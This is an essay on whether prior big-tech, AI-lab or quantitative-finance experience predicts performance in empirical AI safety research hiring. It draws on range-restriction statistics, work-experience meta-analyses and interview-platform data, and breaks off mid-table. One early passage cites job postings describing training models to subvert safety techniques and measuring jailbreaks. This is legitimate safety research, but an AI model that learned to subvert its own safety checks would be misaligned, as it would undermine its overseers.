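# Big-tech, AI-lab and quantitative-finance experience as a predictor of success in empirical AI safety work

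## What a work record can show about a research hire

Empirical AI safety work is research that tests or improves the safety of AI systems by running experiments on real models. Teams that do this work at AI companies and nonprofits often have to choose between two kinds of applicant. One has spent five years as an engineer at a big technology company, or as a quant (a researcher, trader or engineer at a firm that trades by mathematical models), and has never published a paper. The other finished a degree last year, has one small paper on, say, detecting when a language model is lying, and has never worked in industry. With one place to fill, the team has to decide which record is better evidence of good future work.

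The job is usually that of a research engineer, who mainly builds and runs experiments and writes the software for them. Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* gives a fair picture of the work. Its sample projects include training language models to subvert Anthropic's own safety techniques, to see how well they can do it, and running experiments on AI Debate, in which models argue against one another. Other projects involve building tools, such as software that measures the effectiveness of new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) or scripts that generate test questions in bulk. People in the role also contribute ideas, figures and text to papers. In a related job, *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*, the main task is to design and build the platform Anthropic uses to measure its models' capabilities and safety.

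For its alignment role, Anthropic wants significant software, machine learning or research engineering experience, plus some experience contributing to empirical AI research. The posting lists having written papers lower down, among the things strong candidates "may also" have. That helps engineers, but someone who has spent five years on a payments system would still lack the AI research experience. A recent graduate has the opposite problem, with some research experience but too little engineering. A posting is also only evidence of what an employer wants, which may or may not match who does well after joining.

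### Execution skill and research taste

Doing well in the job takes both execution skill and research taste, which a hiring team can easily confuse. Execution skill is the ability to quickly turn a chosen research question into working code, sound experiments and results. Research taste is judgment about which questions and directions are worth pursuing, and when to drop one. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship placing early-career researchers with AI safety mentors, reached much the same definition of taste after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its definition also includes scoping projects sensibly and setting priorities without constant guidance.

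In a project that trains a model to subvert a safety technique, an engineer with strong execution skill gets the training run working in a few days, notices that the evaluation script is leaking answers, fixes it, and produces clean results. Judging whether those results matter takes research taste. If the attacking model is too weak to beat any defence, its failure is no evidence that this particular defence works, and somebody should notice that before the run starts. The team lead can do this if the team has a settled agenda, but otherwise the new hire needs to.

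Execution skill and taste overlap in practice. Anthropic says in another posting that it looks for people who see research and engineering as "two sides of the same coin", and debugging an experiment involves many small decisions about which odd results to investigate. The distinction still matters for hiring because a work record can be good evidence of execution skill but poor evidence of taste.

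### Four facts behind one line of a CV

A line such as "software engineer, 2020–2025" at a famous company can indicate that the person passed a hard hiring filter, trained there, produced identifiable work there, and may have given up pay to leave. Some of these are true without the others more often than one might think. Someone who turned down an offer passed the filter, but none of the rest applies. Someone whose startup the company bought may have trained there without going through the usual interview.

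Passing the old employer's hiring filter shows that other assessors approved the candidate, probably after testing coding and problem solving. That is decent evidence of execution skill at the time of the interview, five years ago. It is weak evidence of taste, because interviewers normally supply the question. It is also less useful once the safety team runs its own test. Anthropic conducts all its interviews for the alignment role in Python, so it gets a more recent measure of coding ability, and the old employer's assessment can add only what the new interview misses. That assessment is much more useful to a small organisation with many CVs and nobody free to interview.

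Work experience can teach skills that interviews don't measure, such as working in a codebase that hundreds of people share, taking criticism of one's code, and keeping a program running across many machines. Anthropic lists experience with complex shared codebases among its optional qualifications for strong candidates. MATS Research reports that putting safety ideas into production systems at the leading AI companies takes senior engineering skills, which people typically build over years in industry. Jobs teach research taste less consistently. An engineer who completes tasks set by a product manager gets little practice in choosing questions, while a quant who comes up with hypotheses and abandons most of them gets a lot. But profits and losses settle many arguments in quantitative finance, and safety research rarely has so clear a measure of success.

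Work that can be traced to the candidate is the richest evidence, but these employers make it hard to get. Trading firms keep their methods secret, and a big company's product may have hundreds of contributors. An assessor can judge execution directly if the candidate can point to public code, talk through a design, or name a former manager who will explain who did what. The assessor can also judge taste by asking what the candidate considered and dropped, and why. The other applicant's paper is the same kind of evidence, but it can also be hard to attribute, because a supervisor may have picked the question. Some organisations told MATS Research that even three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who execute well only under close supervision.

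Taking a large pay cut to work on safety is evidence of motivation, since the person presumably cares about safety, or at least about something other than money. Anthropic does ask for people who care about the impacts of AI. But moving to one of the best-funded employers may not involve a pay cut. One version of the alignment posting offered a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000 plus equity, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) gave a range of $350,000 to $500,000. A senior quant might still lose money by moving there, while a mid-career software engineer might gain. Leaving the same job for a nonprofit that pays a fraction of this would be much clearer evidence of motivation. A pay cut shows almost nothing about execution or taste, except that a firm that paid someone a great deal to stay probably thought they were good at their old job.

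So there are reasons to expect the engineer's five years to be informative about execution and less informative about taste, while what they indicate about motivation is hard to predict. These arguments are only plausible. We would need data to know whether people with such records do better, and hiring data can easily mislead.

### Measuring a signal

A signal is an observable fact about a candidate that an assessor uses to guess future performance. Its predictive validity is its correlation with later job performance. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), writing about medical school admissions, similarly define a test's predictive validity as the correlation of its scores with an outcome. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. With a single signal, squaring the correlation gives R-squared, the share of the variation in performance associated with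 variation in the signal. A correlation of 0.3, respectable for a hiring signal, gives an R-squared of only 0.09, or 9 percent.

When the outcome is yes or no, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve") instead. For a selection decision, this is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen selected person above a randomly chosen rejected one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This AUC measures agreement with the people who made the selection, so if they were wrong about what matters, a score could have a high AUC and still be unrelated to how well people do the work.

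The central difficulty here is range restriction, the shrinking of a correlation when researchers measure it only among people already selected. This arises because a team normally has performance reviews only for the people it hired.

Suppose that coding skill, C, and research judgment, R, are independent of each other, and that each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Performance is C + 2R, so judgment counts double. The team admits anyone for whom C + R is at least 1, which is to say anyone with at least one of the two strengths. There are then four kinds of applicant, all equally common:

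| Coding skill (C) | Research judgment (R) | Performance (C + 2R) | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | yes |

Among all applicants, those who can code average 2 in performance and those who can't average 1. The covariance of C with performance (a measure of how much the two vary together) is 1/4. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1/2 for C and √5/2 for performance. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, and an R-squared of 0.20.

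Among the people admitted, the coders still average 2, because the team admitted all of them. The only non-coders admitted are those with good judgment, and they score 2 as well. The correlation between coding ability and performance within the team is therefore exactly 0, so knowing whether a colleague can code doesn't help predict how well that colleague performs.

Between two people with equal judgment, the one who can code always performs a point better, but a manager who went through the team's reviews could easily conclude that the coding test was a waste of time. This happens because of the admission rule. Anyone admitted who lacks one strength must have the other, so C and R, which are unrelated among applicants, correlate at −0.5 among those admitted. Team members who can't code therefore have better judgment on average, which offsets the point they lose by not coding. The AUC for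 predicting admission can also mislead, because coding and judgment both score 0.83 although judgment matters twice as much to the work.

The exact zero comes from the choice of weights. If judgment counted the same as coding, the correlation between coding and performance would fall from 0.71 among applicants to 0.50 among those admitted. If judgment counted triple, it would fall from 0.32 to −0.19, and coding skill would look like a handicap. If coding contributed nothing to performance but the team still selected for it, the correlation among those admitted would be −0.5. A zero among hired people can therefore be evidence that a signal is useful, but only if the team selected on that signal and let it make up for weakness elsewhere. If the team ignored coding when it hired, a zero means that coding didn't predict performance. A finding that former Google engineers do no better than their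 colleagues on a safety team is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the Google name helped them get in.

### The same pattern in real selection

Basketball is a well-known example of this selection effect. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, a study of university admissions, also analyzes 540 players from the 2018 season of the National Basketball Association. Height had no significant correlation with points scored or with an all-round measure of a player's contribution, even though the players ranged widely in height, from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches. Height helps in basketball, but a man of 5 feet 9 who reaches that league must be extraordinary in other ways.

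Zimmermann and colleagues simulated the effect of selection at a medical school that admits the top fifth of 1,000 applicants on the sum of a test score and school grades. Among applicants, test scores and grades were uncorrelated, and the test had a true correlation of about 0.6 with later success. Among the students admitted, test scores and grades correlated at −0.71, and the test's correlation with success fell to 0.37. Their real data, from Hamburg in 2011, looked similar. The school took 207 of 714 applicants, and among those 207 its science test correlated at 0.39 with exam results over the first two years. After correction, the estimate was 0.59. School grades correlated at −0.06 with exam results, but the figure rose to 0.14 when the researchers controlled for test scores.

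Corrections of this kind rest on assumptions about people nobody observed, but the US Army Air Forces did observe such people during the Second World War. In *Problems and Techniques*, Thorndike (1947) describes an experimental group of 1,036 men who took the pilot aptitude tests and entered training whatever their scores. The combined pilot score correlated at 0.64 with success in training across the whole group, but at only 0.18 among the 136 men who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war. The correlation for a test of complex coordination fell from 0.40 to −0.03. Thorndike cautions that 136 men is a small group and the exact figures are unstable, but drops of this size are hard to explain by chance alone. If the Air Forces had looked only at qualified trainees, they might have discarded a good set of tests.

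There is a standard formula for undoing the damage. Let r be the correlation among the people selected, and let u be the standard deviation of the signal among all applicants divided by its standard deviation among those selected. The estimated correlation among all applicants, ρ, is then

ρ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017) work through an example in *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* where the observed correlation, r, is 0.30 and selection has halved the spread of the signal, so u is 2. Correcting for this range restriction gives a correlation of 0.6/√1.27, or 0.53.

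The correction would not help with the coding example, because it turns an r of zero into a ρ of zero whatever the value of u. The spread of coding skill hardly changes there (its standard deviation drops from 0.50 to 0.47), since nearly all the drop in the correlation comes from letting one strength offset the lack of another. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, explain that this version of the formula fits only selection directly on the one signal, and that it can't repair a correlation whose sign has flipped. They recommend a multivariate correction for selection on several things at once. That method would recover the 0.45 exactly if both scores were available for every applicant, but few safety teams are likely to have scored every applicant's research taste.

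The comparison group also matters. Carretta and Ree describe a law school that corrects its figures using national test norms, when the right reference group is the people who apply to that school. For a safety team, the right group is its own applicants, who may be much stronger than software engineers in general. Zimmermann and colleagues add that people who know about a test in advance tend not to apply if they doubt they will do well, so some selection happens before anyone applies. A posting that asks for significant engineering experience probably has the same effect. Small samples are another problem. In the medical school simulations, the corrected estimates became markedly less precise as the share admitted fell from 30 percent to 10 percent, even though that still left 100 admitted students, more than many safety teams have.

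### What a proper test would need

The cleanest design would copy the wartime one and hire applicants regardless of their records. A safety team seems very unlikely to agree to that, with salaries above $300,000 and few senior people to supervise newcomers. A more realistic study would compare how well hires from AI labs, technology companies, trading firms and elsewhere do, with enough people in each group for a useful comparison. Ideally it would include some people who were offered a job at a famous firm and declined it, to help separate the effect of the firm's selection from that of its training.

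It would also follow up the applicants whom the team rejected. Some of them will join other labs or publish papers, and somebody can judge that work. It would also rate execution and taste separately, preferably with raters who haven't seen the CV. In the coding example, the single performance score hid the value of coding, which a separate rating for execution would have shown even among the people admitted.

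The available evidence supplies parts of such a study. Personnel psychologists have compared experience with performance in many other occupations, and interview scores for software engineers are available by former employer. AI labs have recruited general software engineers and quants, which at least shows whom they were willing to hire. Anthropic has given performance engineers a take-home test that resembles the job. MATS has coding scores and mentors' ratings for its fellows. Some newer tests score research judgment by itself, and hiring managers have described what they trust.

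## Studies of work experience and job performance

Work by the management researcher Chad Van Iddekinge and his co-authors suggests that employers' preference for experience is mostly a mistake. In LSE Business Review, they note that more than 80 percent of the online job ads in one analysis required or preferred experience, even for many entry-level jobs.

*A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 81 independent samples of workers. Prehire experience is what people acquire before they join their current employer, which is the kind an applicant's CV shows. Across 44 samples with 11,785 people, it had a corrected correlation of 0.06 with job performance. (A corrected correlation estimates what researchers would find with better data, for instance if performance ratings contained no random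 error.) That gives an R-squared of 0.0036, so differences in experience were associated with less than half a percent of the variation in performance.

Experience predicted performance in training slightly better, with a correlation of 0.11 across 21 samples and 8,176 people. Its correlation with turnover was 0.00 across 32 samples and 11,676 people.

Irrelevant experience does not appear to explain the low average correlation. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues looked only at experience with tasks, jobs or occupations relevant to the current position, the correlation with job performance was still just 0.07. Prehire experience did predict performance somewhat better when people had just started a new job, and experience with particular tasks predicted performance in training, but both findings rest on small subsets of the studies.

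Range restriction may have lowered these figures, but it would have to be severe to change the conclusion. If hiring had halved the spread of experience, the standard correction would raise a correlation of 0.06 only to 0.12.

A more likely explanation is that the usual measures of experience are crude. An employer who knows that someone held a job for five years still doesn't know how well they did it, and two jobs with the same title can involve quite different work. In Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), Van Iddekinge advises employers to look for better ways to measure experience rather than ignore it.

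### Why an earlier estimate was higher

Quinones, Ford and Teachout (2001), in *The Relationship Between Work Experience and Job Performance*, a reprint of a 1995 article, reached a much more favourable estimate. They combined 44 correlations from 22 studies, with 25,911 people in total, and got a corrected correlation of 0.27. They also sorted the studies by how the original researchers had measured experience:

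| Measure of experience | Number of correlations | Corrected correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| **By kind of measure** | | |
| Amount, such as how often someone has done a task | 5 | 0.43 |
| Time, such as months in a job | 35 | 0.27 |
| Type, such as similarity to an earlier job | 4 | 0.21 |
| **By what the experience was of** | | |
| A task | 6 | 0.41 |
| A job | 30 | 0.27 |
| An organisation | 8 | 0.16 |

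Most of these studies measured time in the current job or company, which is the main reason for the gap between 0.27 and 0.06. One compared how long managers had run their restaurants with the restaurants' profits. Time in the current job has two advantages as a predictor that an applicant's years at a previous company lack. A manager who has spent ten years in one restaurant knows its staff, suppliers and regular customers, and can't take much of that knowledge to another employer. People who do badly also tend to leave or lose their jobs, so a long-serving group has probably lost some of its weakest members.

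The same caution applies to the 0.43 for amount and the 0.41 for tasks, although these figures look most useful for hiring. In one of the studies behind them, researchers asked Army mechanics how often they had repaired starters and generators, then gave them a hands-on proficiency test. Unsurprisingly, practice at a repair goes with skill at that repair. The choice of outcome may also have raised the correlations, because experience correlated at 0.39 with objective measures such as work samples and sales, but at only 0.24 with ratings by supervisors, colleagues or the workers themselves. Quinones and colleagues suggest that raters expect more of experienced workers, so a weak newcomer can get the same score as an average worker with more experience.

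Counting tasks is still a sensible way to measure experience, because two people with equal time in a job can have done very different work, and a count comes closer to what each of them practised. But it has rarely been tested on experience gained at another employer.

### Experience compared with interviews and tests

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, re-estimated how well the common alternatives to work experience predict overall job performance. They concluded that earlier researchers had often overcorrected for range restriction by taking large corrections from studies of applicants and applying them to studies of existing employees, where the restriction is usually small.

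*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) compares the old and new figures. The last column below gives the range that should cover the middle 80 percent of settings, calculated from the paper's standard deviations.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Middle 80 percent of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
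| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same planned questions and score the answers the same way. A work sample is a test that resembles the job, such as Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers. Both predict performance far better than years of experience do. The 0.07 for experience probably doesn't independently confirm the 0.06 above, because Sackett and colleagues reworked existing meta-analyses rather than collecting new studies.

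These correlations can be converted into differences in output. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* cites an estimate that the top 1 percent of workers in highly complex jobs outperform average workers by 127 percent. If output follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is then about 48 percent of the average. On that assumption, someone who scores one standard deviation above the average applicant in a structured interview should produce about 20 percent more than average. The corresponding gain is about 16 percent for a work sample and 3 percent for years of experience. These figures are rough, and most of the underlying studies probably used supervisors' ratings rather than output, but years of experience trails the other two by enough that the gap would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal.

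Structured interviews at the bottom of their validity range predict performance no better than the average unstructured interview, so a team can't assume that writing down ten questions will give its interview a validity of 0.42. Sackett and colleagues suggest that differences in design quality explain part of this variation.

Oh, Le and Roth dispute the lower estimates from Sackett and colleagues, arguing that range restriction can be substantial even among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen when an employer hired no more than a tenth of applicants and chose them on something that correlates above 0.70 with the test in question, but they think few of the studies fit that description. A popular AI lab may well be that selective, so their estimates could understate how well a good test would sort its applicants.

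The biodata row is the most interesting for anyone who reads CVs. Biodata questionnaires cover a person's past, and "empirically keyed" means that the designers weighted each answer by how well it had predicted performance. At 0.38, a person's history predicts performance well when someone has worked out which parts of it matter. Working that out takes a large validation sample, which a safety team with 20 researchers doesn't have.

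Experience can still help the candidate. Sackett and colleagues point out that job knowledge tests and work samples suit only people who have already had a chance to learn the job. Five years of engineering may be what enables a candidate to pass such a test, but once the team has the result, it may have little reason to give extra credit for those years.

### Habits that come with experience

Some evidence even suggests that the extra credit should be negative. In *Unpacking Prior Experience*, Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2008) studied the call centres of a large American insurer. Their sample contained 771 applicants, of whom the insurer hired 197, nearly all as claims adjusters, who investigate and settle customers' claims. The researchers used CVs and application forms to work out how many months each person had previously spent in the same occupation. The insurer also gave them two separate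 ratings of its employees: an assessment of knowledge and skill, averaged over 11 areas, and the annual performance review that determined merit pay.

The study included records of rejected applicants, which made it possible to adjust for who got hired. The adjustment used the local unemployment rate, which affected an applicant's chances of being hired but presumably not how well that person later handled claims. Prior experience also varied about as much among the people hired as among all applicants, so range restriction on experience is unlikely to explain the findings.

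Taken alone, prior experience didn't predict performance, because two effects of nearly equal size offset each other. People with more experience had higher skill ratings, and people with higher skill ratings got better reviews. But among people with the same skill rating, those with more prior experience got worse reviews.

Dokko and colleagues measured experience as the logarithm of months. Each one-unit increase in this measure was associated with a 0.06-point increase in the skill rating, and each point of skill with 0.86 more points on the six-point performance scale. Multiplying these gives a benefit of about 0.05 points through skill, against a direct effect of −0.06. Someone with five years of experience instead of one would gain about 0.08 points through skill and lose about 0.10 directly. Both amounts are small compared with the reviews' standard deviation of 0.66.

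Dokko and colleagues favour the explanation that people bring habits as well as skills to a new job. Many insurers expect adjusters to negotiate settlements with customers. InsurCo charged high prices and competed on service, so an adjuster who haggled did the job badly by its standards. One manager described an adjuster who had come from another insurer. When a customer complained that an appraiser was late, the adjuster gave the customer the appraiser's phone number. The manager thought the adjuster should have phoned the appraiser and "read him the riot act".

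Several checks fit this account. Experience in other occupations carried no penalty, and neither did having held many jobs. The penalty shrank as supervisors' ratings of an employee's adaptability rose, from about −0.11 at a rating of 2 out of 5 to roughly zero at a rating of 5. It was also smaller among people who said they fitted in with InsurCo's culture, though that result comes from only 104 employees.

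These checks don't rule out another explanation. Suppose two adjusters have the same skill rating, but one needed five years to reach it and the other needed one. The slower learner may well be less able in ways that affect the performance review but not the skill rating. The negative effect would then not come from bad habits. Either way, if two applicants do equally well on a test, the one with the longer career isn't obviously the better hire.

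The benefit of prior experience also shrank the longer people had worked at InsurCo. The estimated effect of a unit of prior experience on skill was about 0.17 six months into the job and about 0.05 four years in. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that experience predicts performance better at the start of a new job. The penalty, however, didn't detectably fade with time.

### Star analysts who changed banks

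Stock analysts, who study companies and advise investors on their shares, are somewhat closer to AI researchers than call-centre claims adjusters are, and their employers include some of the most prestigious in finance. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They counted an analyst as a star if *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked them among the best in an industry in any of those years. The magazine bases its rankings on scores from the money managers who use the analysts' research, and fewer than 5 percent of analysts made the list in 1996.

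Analysts are a good test of how well performance carries over from one employer to another. When they change banks, they usually stay in New York, cover the same industry and serve the same investors, so the employer is the main thing that changes. Eighty-five percent of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street believed that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the bank.

Judging by the rankings, 46 percent of the analysts did poorly in the year after they changed employers. Performance fell by about 20 percent on average and hadn't recovered five years later.

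Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) report in *Can They Take It With Them?* that the drop was largest for analysts who went to firms with lesser capabilities and for those who moved alone. Analysts who moved between equivalent firms did worse for two years. Those who moved to better firms, or took colleagues with them, had no significant decline. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told the researchers about spending three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill would have found in under an hour.

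Moving may have hurt analysts' performance less than the average drop suggests. Analysts are most attractive to other banks just after an unusually good year, which tends to be followed by a more ordinary one wherever they work. The rankings also partly measure visibility, which a bank with a strong sales force can provide. But neither problem easily explains why the direction of the move mattered so much, unless the analysts who moved down were already in decline.

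### What this means for an engineer or a quant

Very little of this evidence is about employers' prestige, because the meta-analyses covered the amount, duration and type of people's experience. Bidwell, Won and colleagues (2015) do address it in *I Used to Work at Goldman Sachs!*, using a survey of careers in investment banking. They argue that high-status firms can hire abler people because those people value the name on their CV. Bidwell told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that the attraction isn't better pay or more interesting work. But their theory makes predictions about wages, which reflect what employers believe about someone's ability and don't show how well that person performs in the next job.

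The jobs studied are another reason these findings may not apply to AI safety work. The studies that Quinones and colleagues combined covered workers ranging from garment workers and mechanics to managers, and few studies of this kind have looked at researchers. Overall performance ratings also don't separate execution skill from research taste.

With those limits, a safety team has good reason to give an applicant almost no credit for the number of years they spent at a big technology company. It would do better to ask how many times they have done specific tasks, such as launching and debugging a training run or building an evaluation from scratch. The evidence for counting tasks is suggestive at best, but the answers also give an interviewer something to follow up. If experience mostly provides a head start, it is worth more to a team that needs someone productive within a month than to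 one hiring for the next five years.

The effect of habits is harder to judge. Dokko and colleagues expect habits to cause the most trouble when two jobs look alike but differ underneath, a description that fits product engineering and research engineering fairly well. The language and tools may be the same, but an engineer used to writing code that must run for years could spend a week polishing a script that the team will use once. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. An engineer who quickly drops old habits might not have this problem.

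The main worry with a quant's track record is how much of it is due to the firm. Groysberg and colleagues cite a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers that attributed 30 percent of a fund's performance to the manager and 70 percent to the institution. A quant's profits may depend just as heavily on the firm's data, trading systems and colleagues, so it helps to know what the firm supplied before treating a profitable strategy as evidence of the applicant's own skill. The analysts' results also suggest giving the record less weight if the quant is moving alone to a small nonprofit than if they are joining a large AI lab with plenty of computing power and engineering support. This is an extrapolation, because the analysts kept doing the same job and the quant would be starting a different one.

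## Employer names and interview scores among software engineers

Interviewing.io, a platform where software engineers practise technical interviews anonymously, has some of the most direct evidence on how employers' names relate to interview scores, because many of its users report where they work. The business school case study *interviewing.io* (Azoulay, Reavis and King, 2023) describes how the interviews work. An engineer and an interviewer meet online under made-up names and with disguised voices. The interviewer sets a live coding problem, usually about algorithms and data structures, and the engineer talks through a solution while writing it. Afterwards the interviewer rates the engineer and says whether they would have advanced to the next round at a real company.

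The company sells interview practice to engineers and hiring services to employers. It tells employers that they overrate famous employer names and would do better to hire people who have interviewed well on its platform. That gives it a reason to play down the value of those names, so its findings are more convincing when they support it.

### Scores by employer

In *Lessons from 3,000 technical interviews*, Aline Lerner, the company's founder, compared engineers' average technical scores with six facts from their LinkedIn profiles. Scores ran from 1 to 4, and a 3 was generally good enough to go forward. Three of the facts predicted scores to a statistically significant degree. Having taken Udacity or Coursera courses had by far the largest effect, followed by having worked at a top company and then having attended a top computer science school. Having founded a startup, holding a master's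 degree and years of experience didn't predict scores. The result for experience fits the weak correlations personnel psychologists have found.

The courses mattered only for engineers who hadn't been to a top school. Among those engineers, the ones who had taken courses scored significantly better than the top schools' graduates. Lerner suspects that unusually driven people sign up for such courses, but also points out that many of the courses taught algorithms, which the interviews test.

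Lerner's *We analyzed 100K technical interviews to see where the best performers work* ranks individual employers with at least 50 engineers on the platform. The pass rate across all users was 54 percent. Dropbox led the rankings. Engineers from the top ten companies did significantly better than everyone else, but most of the differences within the top ten could easily be due to chance.

Picking the ten companies with the best results and then testing whether they beat the rest also exaggerates the gap. If 30 companies had equally good engineers, and 50 from each took one interview with a 54 percent chance of passing, the highest company pass rate would typically be around 68 percent, because each rate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The largest employers probably had many more than 50 engineers on the platform, and Lerner describes the top ten's lead as highly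 significant, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The engineers also chose to practise, and people who feel they need practice may not be typical of their colleagues.

### Why some of the association is circular

Lerner expected employers to matter in the first analysis, because people who have worked at a top company have already got through "at least one interview gauntlet". This explanation is sensible, but it limits what the scores can show, because big technology companies choose engineers with an interview much like the platform's. A link between a famous employer and a high score therefore partly shows that people who pass this kind of interview once tend to pass it again.

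The platform's practice interviews are very similar to employers' own interviews. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the platform's interviewers had to have recently worked at a FAANG company (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix or Google) or a similar one, and to have conducted at least 20 interviews for an employer. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Comparing interviews at 8 large tech companies* describes algorithmic coding interviews as "everywhere". Dropbox, which ranked highest, also hired through the platform and set an extremely high bar, according to Lerner. Many users who had done well with other companies there failed Dropbox's interview. It would be surprising if the people who passed it did badly in practice interviews.

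An invented example shows how large a gap this could produce. Suppose half of all engineers have drilled interview problems, and big companies hire 40 percent of the drilled engineers and 10 percent of the others. On the platform, 70 percent of the drilled engineers and 30 percent of the others pass. Then 80 percent of engineers at big companies have drilled, compared with 40 percent elsewhere, and the two groups' pass rates are 62 and 46 percent respectively. This 16-point gap would appear even if the big companies taught their engineers nothing and drilling were unrelated to job performance.

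Practice seems to help. Lerner reports that users' chances of passing real interviews double, on average, after five mock interviews. In *How well do LeetCode ratings predict interview performance?*, Mroczka surveyed almost 700 users about LeetCode, a website of practice problems. The number of problems they had solved correlated at 0.27 with their interview ranking and at 0.17 with having worked at a FAANG company. If the number of problems solved were the only link between employer and ranking, the two would correlate at about 0.05 (0.27 times 0.17). The amount of LeetCode practice can therefore explain only a weak association. Real ability could add to that association, as could other things that help in both mock and real interviews, such as staying calm while a stranger watches.

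The scores also seem to be specific to this kind of interview. Some employers instead ask candidates to present past projects in detail, and Azoulay and colleagues note that the platform's scores could not reliably predict who would succeed at companies with unusual interviews. This is a problem for safety teams because explaining a past project is probably closer to research than solving an algorithm puzzle in an hour.

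The scores still have some value, because writing correct code quickly is part of execution skill. Doing it for two different interviewers is better evidence than doing it once, since a single interview is a noisy measure. In *We built an AI model for eng hiring that outperforms recruiters*, Lerner reports that only about 25 percent of engineers perform consistently from one interview to the next. This noise weakens the correlation between employer and score, so employer may be more strongly related to underlying interview skill than the scores suggest.

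Lerner leaves open whether interview skill carries over to the job. *Interviewing is a noisy prediction problem* (2018), a blog post based on hiring experience, calls the correlation between interview results and job performance "really weak", but range restriction could produce a weak correlation there even if the interviews were good. The validity of 0.42 for structured interviews doesn't settle the question either, because interviewers on the platform choose their own content. None of the platform's data measures research output or research taste. MATS's coding scores for its fellows at least come from people doing safety research.

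### How well recruiters read a résumé

A team with 500 applications can't interview everyone, so it matters whether people screening résumés can use employers' names sensibly. Lerner and Bergman, in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, worked with Learning Collider, an academic research lab, to test this. They asked 76 technical recruiters to judge about 30 résumés each, all from engineers who had interviewed on the same platform, and paid them extra for accurate predictions. The recruiters said whether they would interview each engineer and estimated the chance that the engineer would pass a technical interview. The researchers then compared nearly 2,200 judgements of more than 1,000 résumés with the engineers' first results on the platform.

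The recruiters' decisions to interview were right 55 percent of the time. Engineers passed 47 percent of the time when recruiters put their chance of passing at 5 percent or less, and 64 percent of the time when recruiters put it at 95 percent or more. Two recruiters who read the same résumé agreed on whether to interview the person 64 percent of the time, which is not far above the 53 percent expected if each had said yes at random at the overall rate of 62 percent.

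Recruiters were 35 percent more likely to pick someone who had worked at a top firm. They usually cited a missing skill when they explained a rejection, but the best predictor of rejection was not having worked at a top firm.

Recruiters overrated FAANG engineers only slightly, with forecasts that were 4 percentage points too high on average. They were far too pessimistic about the candidates they rated lowest. Across all candidates, their forecasts below 40 percent were 23 points too low. Even an accurate average for FAANG engineers doesn't help much in choosing between two engineers from Google.

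The definition of a top firm is unusually relevant to safety hiring because it includes Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firms Jane Street, Jump Trading and Two Sigma. But the list has more than 60 firms, including Etsy and Peloton, and Lerner and Bergman report one result for all of them. Experience at an AI lab or a trading firm could be a much better or worse signal than experience at the average firm on the list.

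Résumés contain some information that the recruiters missed. The researchers trained two standard machine-learning models on earlier interview results, using only years of experience, whether someone had worked at a top firm or attended a top-ten school, and the person's race and gender. Both models predicted interview results more accurately than the recruiters did, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that advantage came from the employer's name.

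Reading more of the profile isn't enough by itself to predict who will pass an interview. In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, Lerner had an early 2024 version of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, score several thousand LinkedIn profiles for coding ability. Its scores predicted who passed with an AUC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. That is enough to separate engineers with a 45 percent chance of passing from those with a 50 percent chance. Today's models are far more capable and might do better, but they would still be limited by how little some profiles include about a person's work.

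### What the blind hiring programme shows

From 2016 to 2022, the company also arranged about 10,000 real interviews in which employers couldn't see a résumé (Lerner, *For six years, we ran the largest blind eng hiring experiment*). Engineers could take part only if they had scored in the top tenth in at least two practice interviews, according to Azoulay and colleagues. Employers held their usual first technical interview and learned the engineer's identity only if both sides wanted to continue.

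Of the engineers who got offers from top-tier companies, 46 percent had neither a top school nor a top company on their résumé. Some had previously been rejected by the same company on their résumé alone, in one case three times. Lerner uses results like these to argue that pedigree does not predict performance. Lerner's *Why AI can't do hiring* makes a weaker claim, that employment history carries some signal and school carries very little or none.

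The 46 percent can't show that employers' names carry no information, because it depends on how many engineers without a famous name were in the pool to begin with. Here are three invented pools of 1,000 engineers, where a "famous name" means a top school or a top company:

| | Names help | Names make no difference | Names hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers with a famous name | 370 | 540 | 700 |
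| Their pass rate | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Engineers without one | 630 | 460 | 300 |
| Their pass rate | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Passed, with a famous name | 148 | 162 | 140 |
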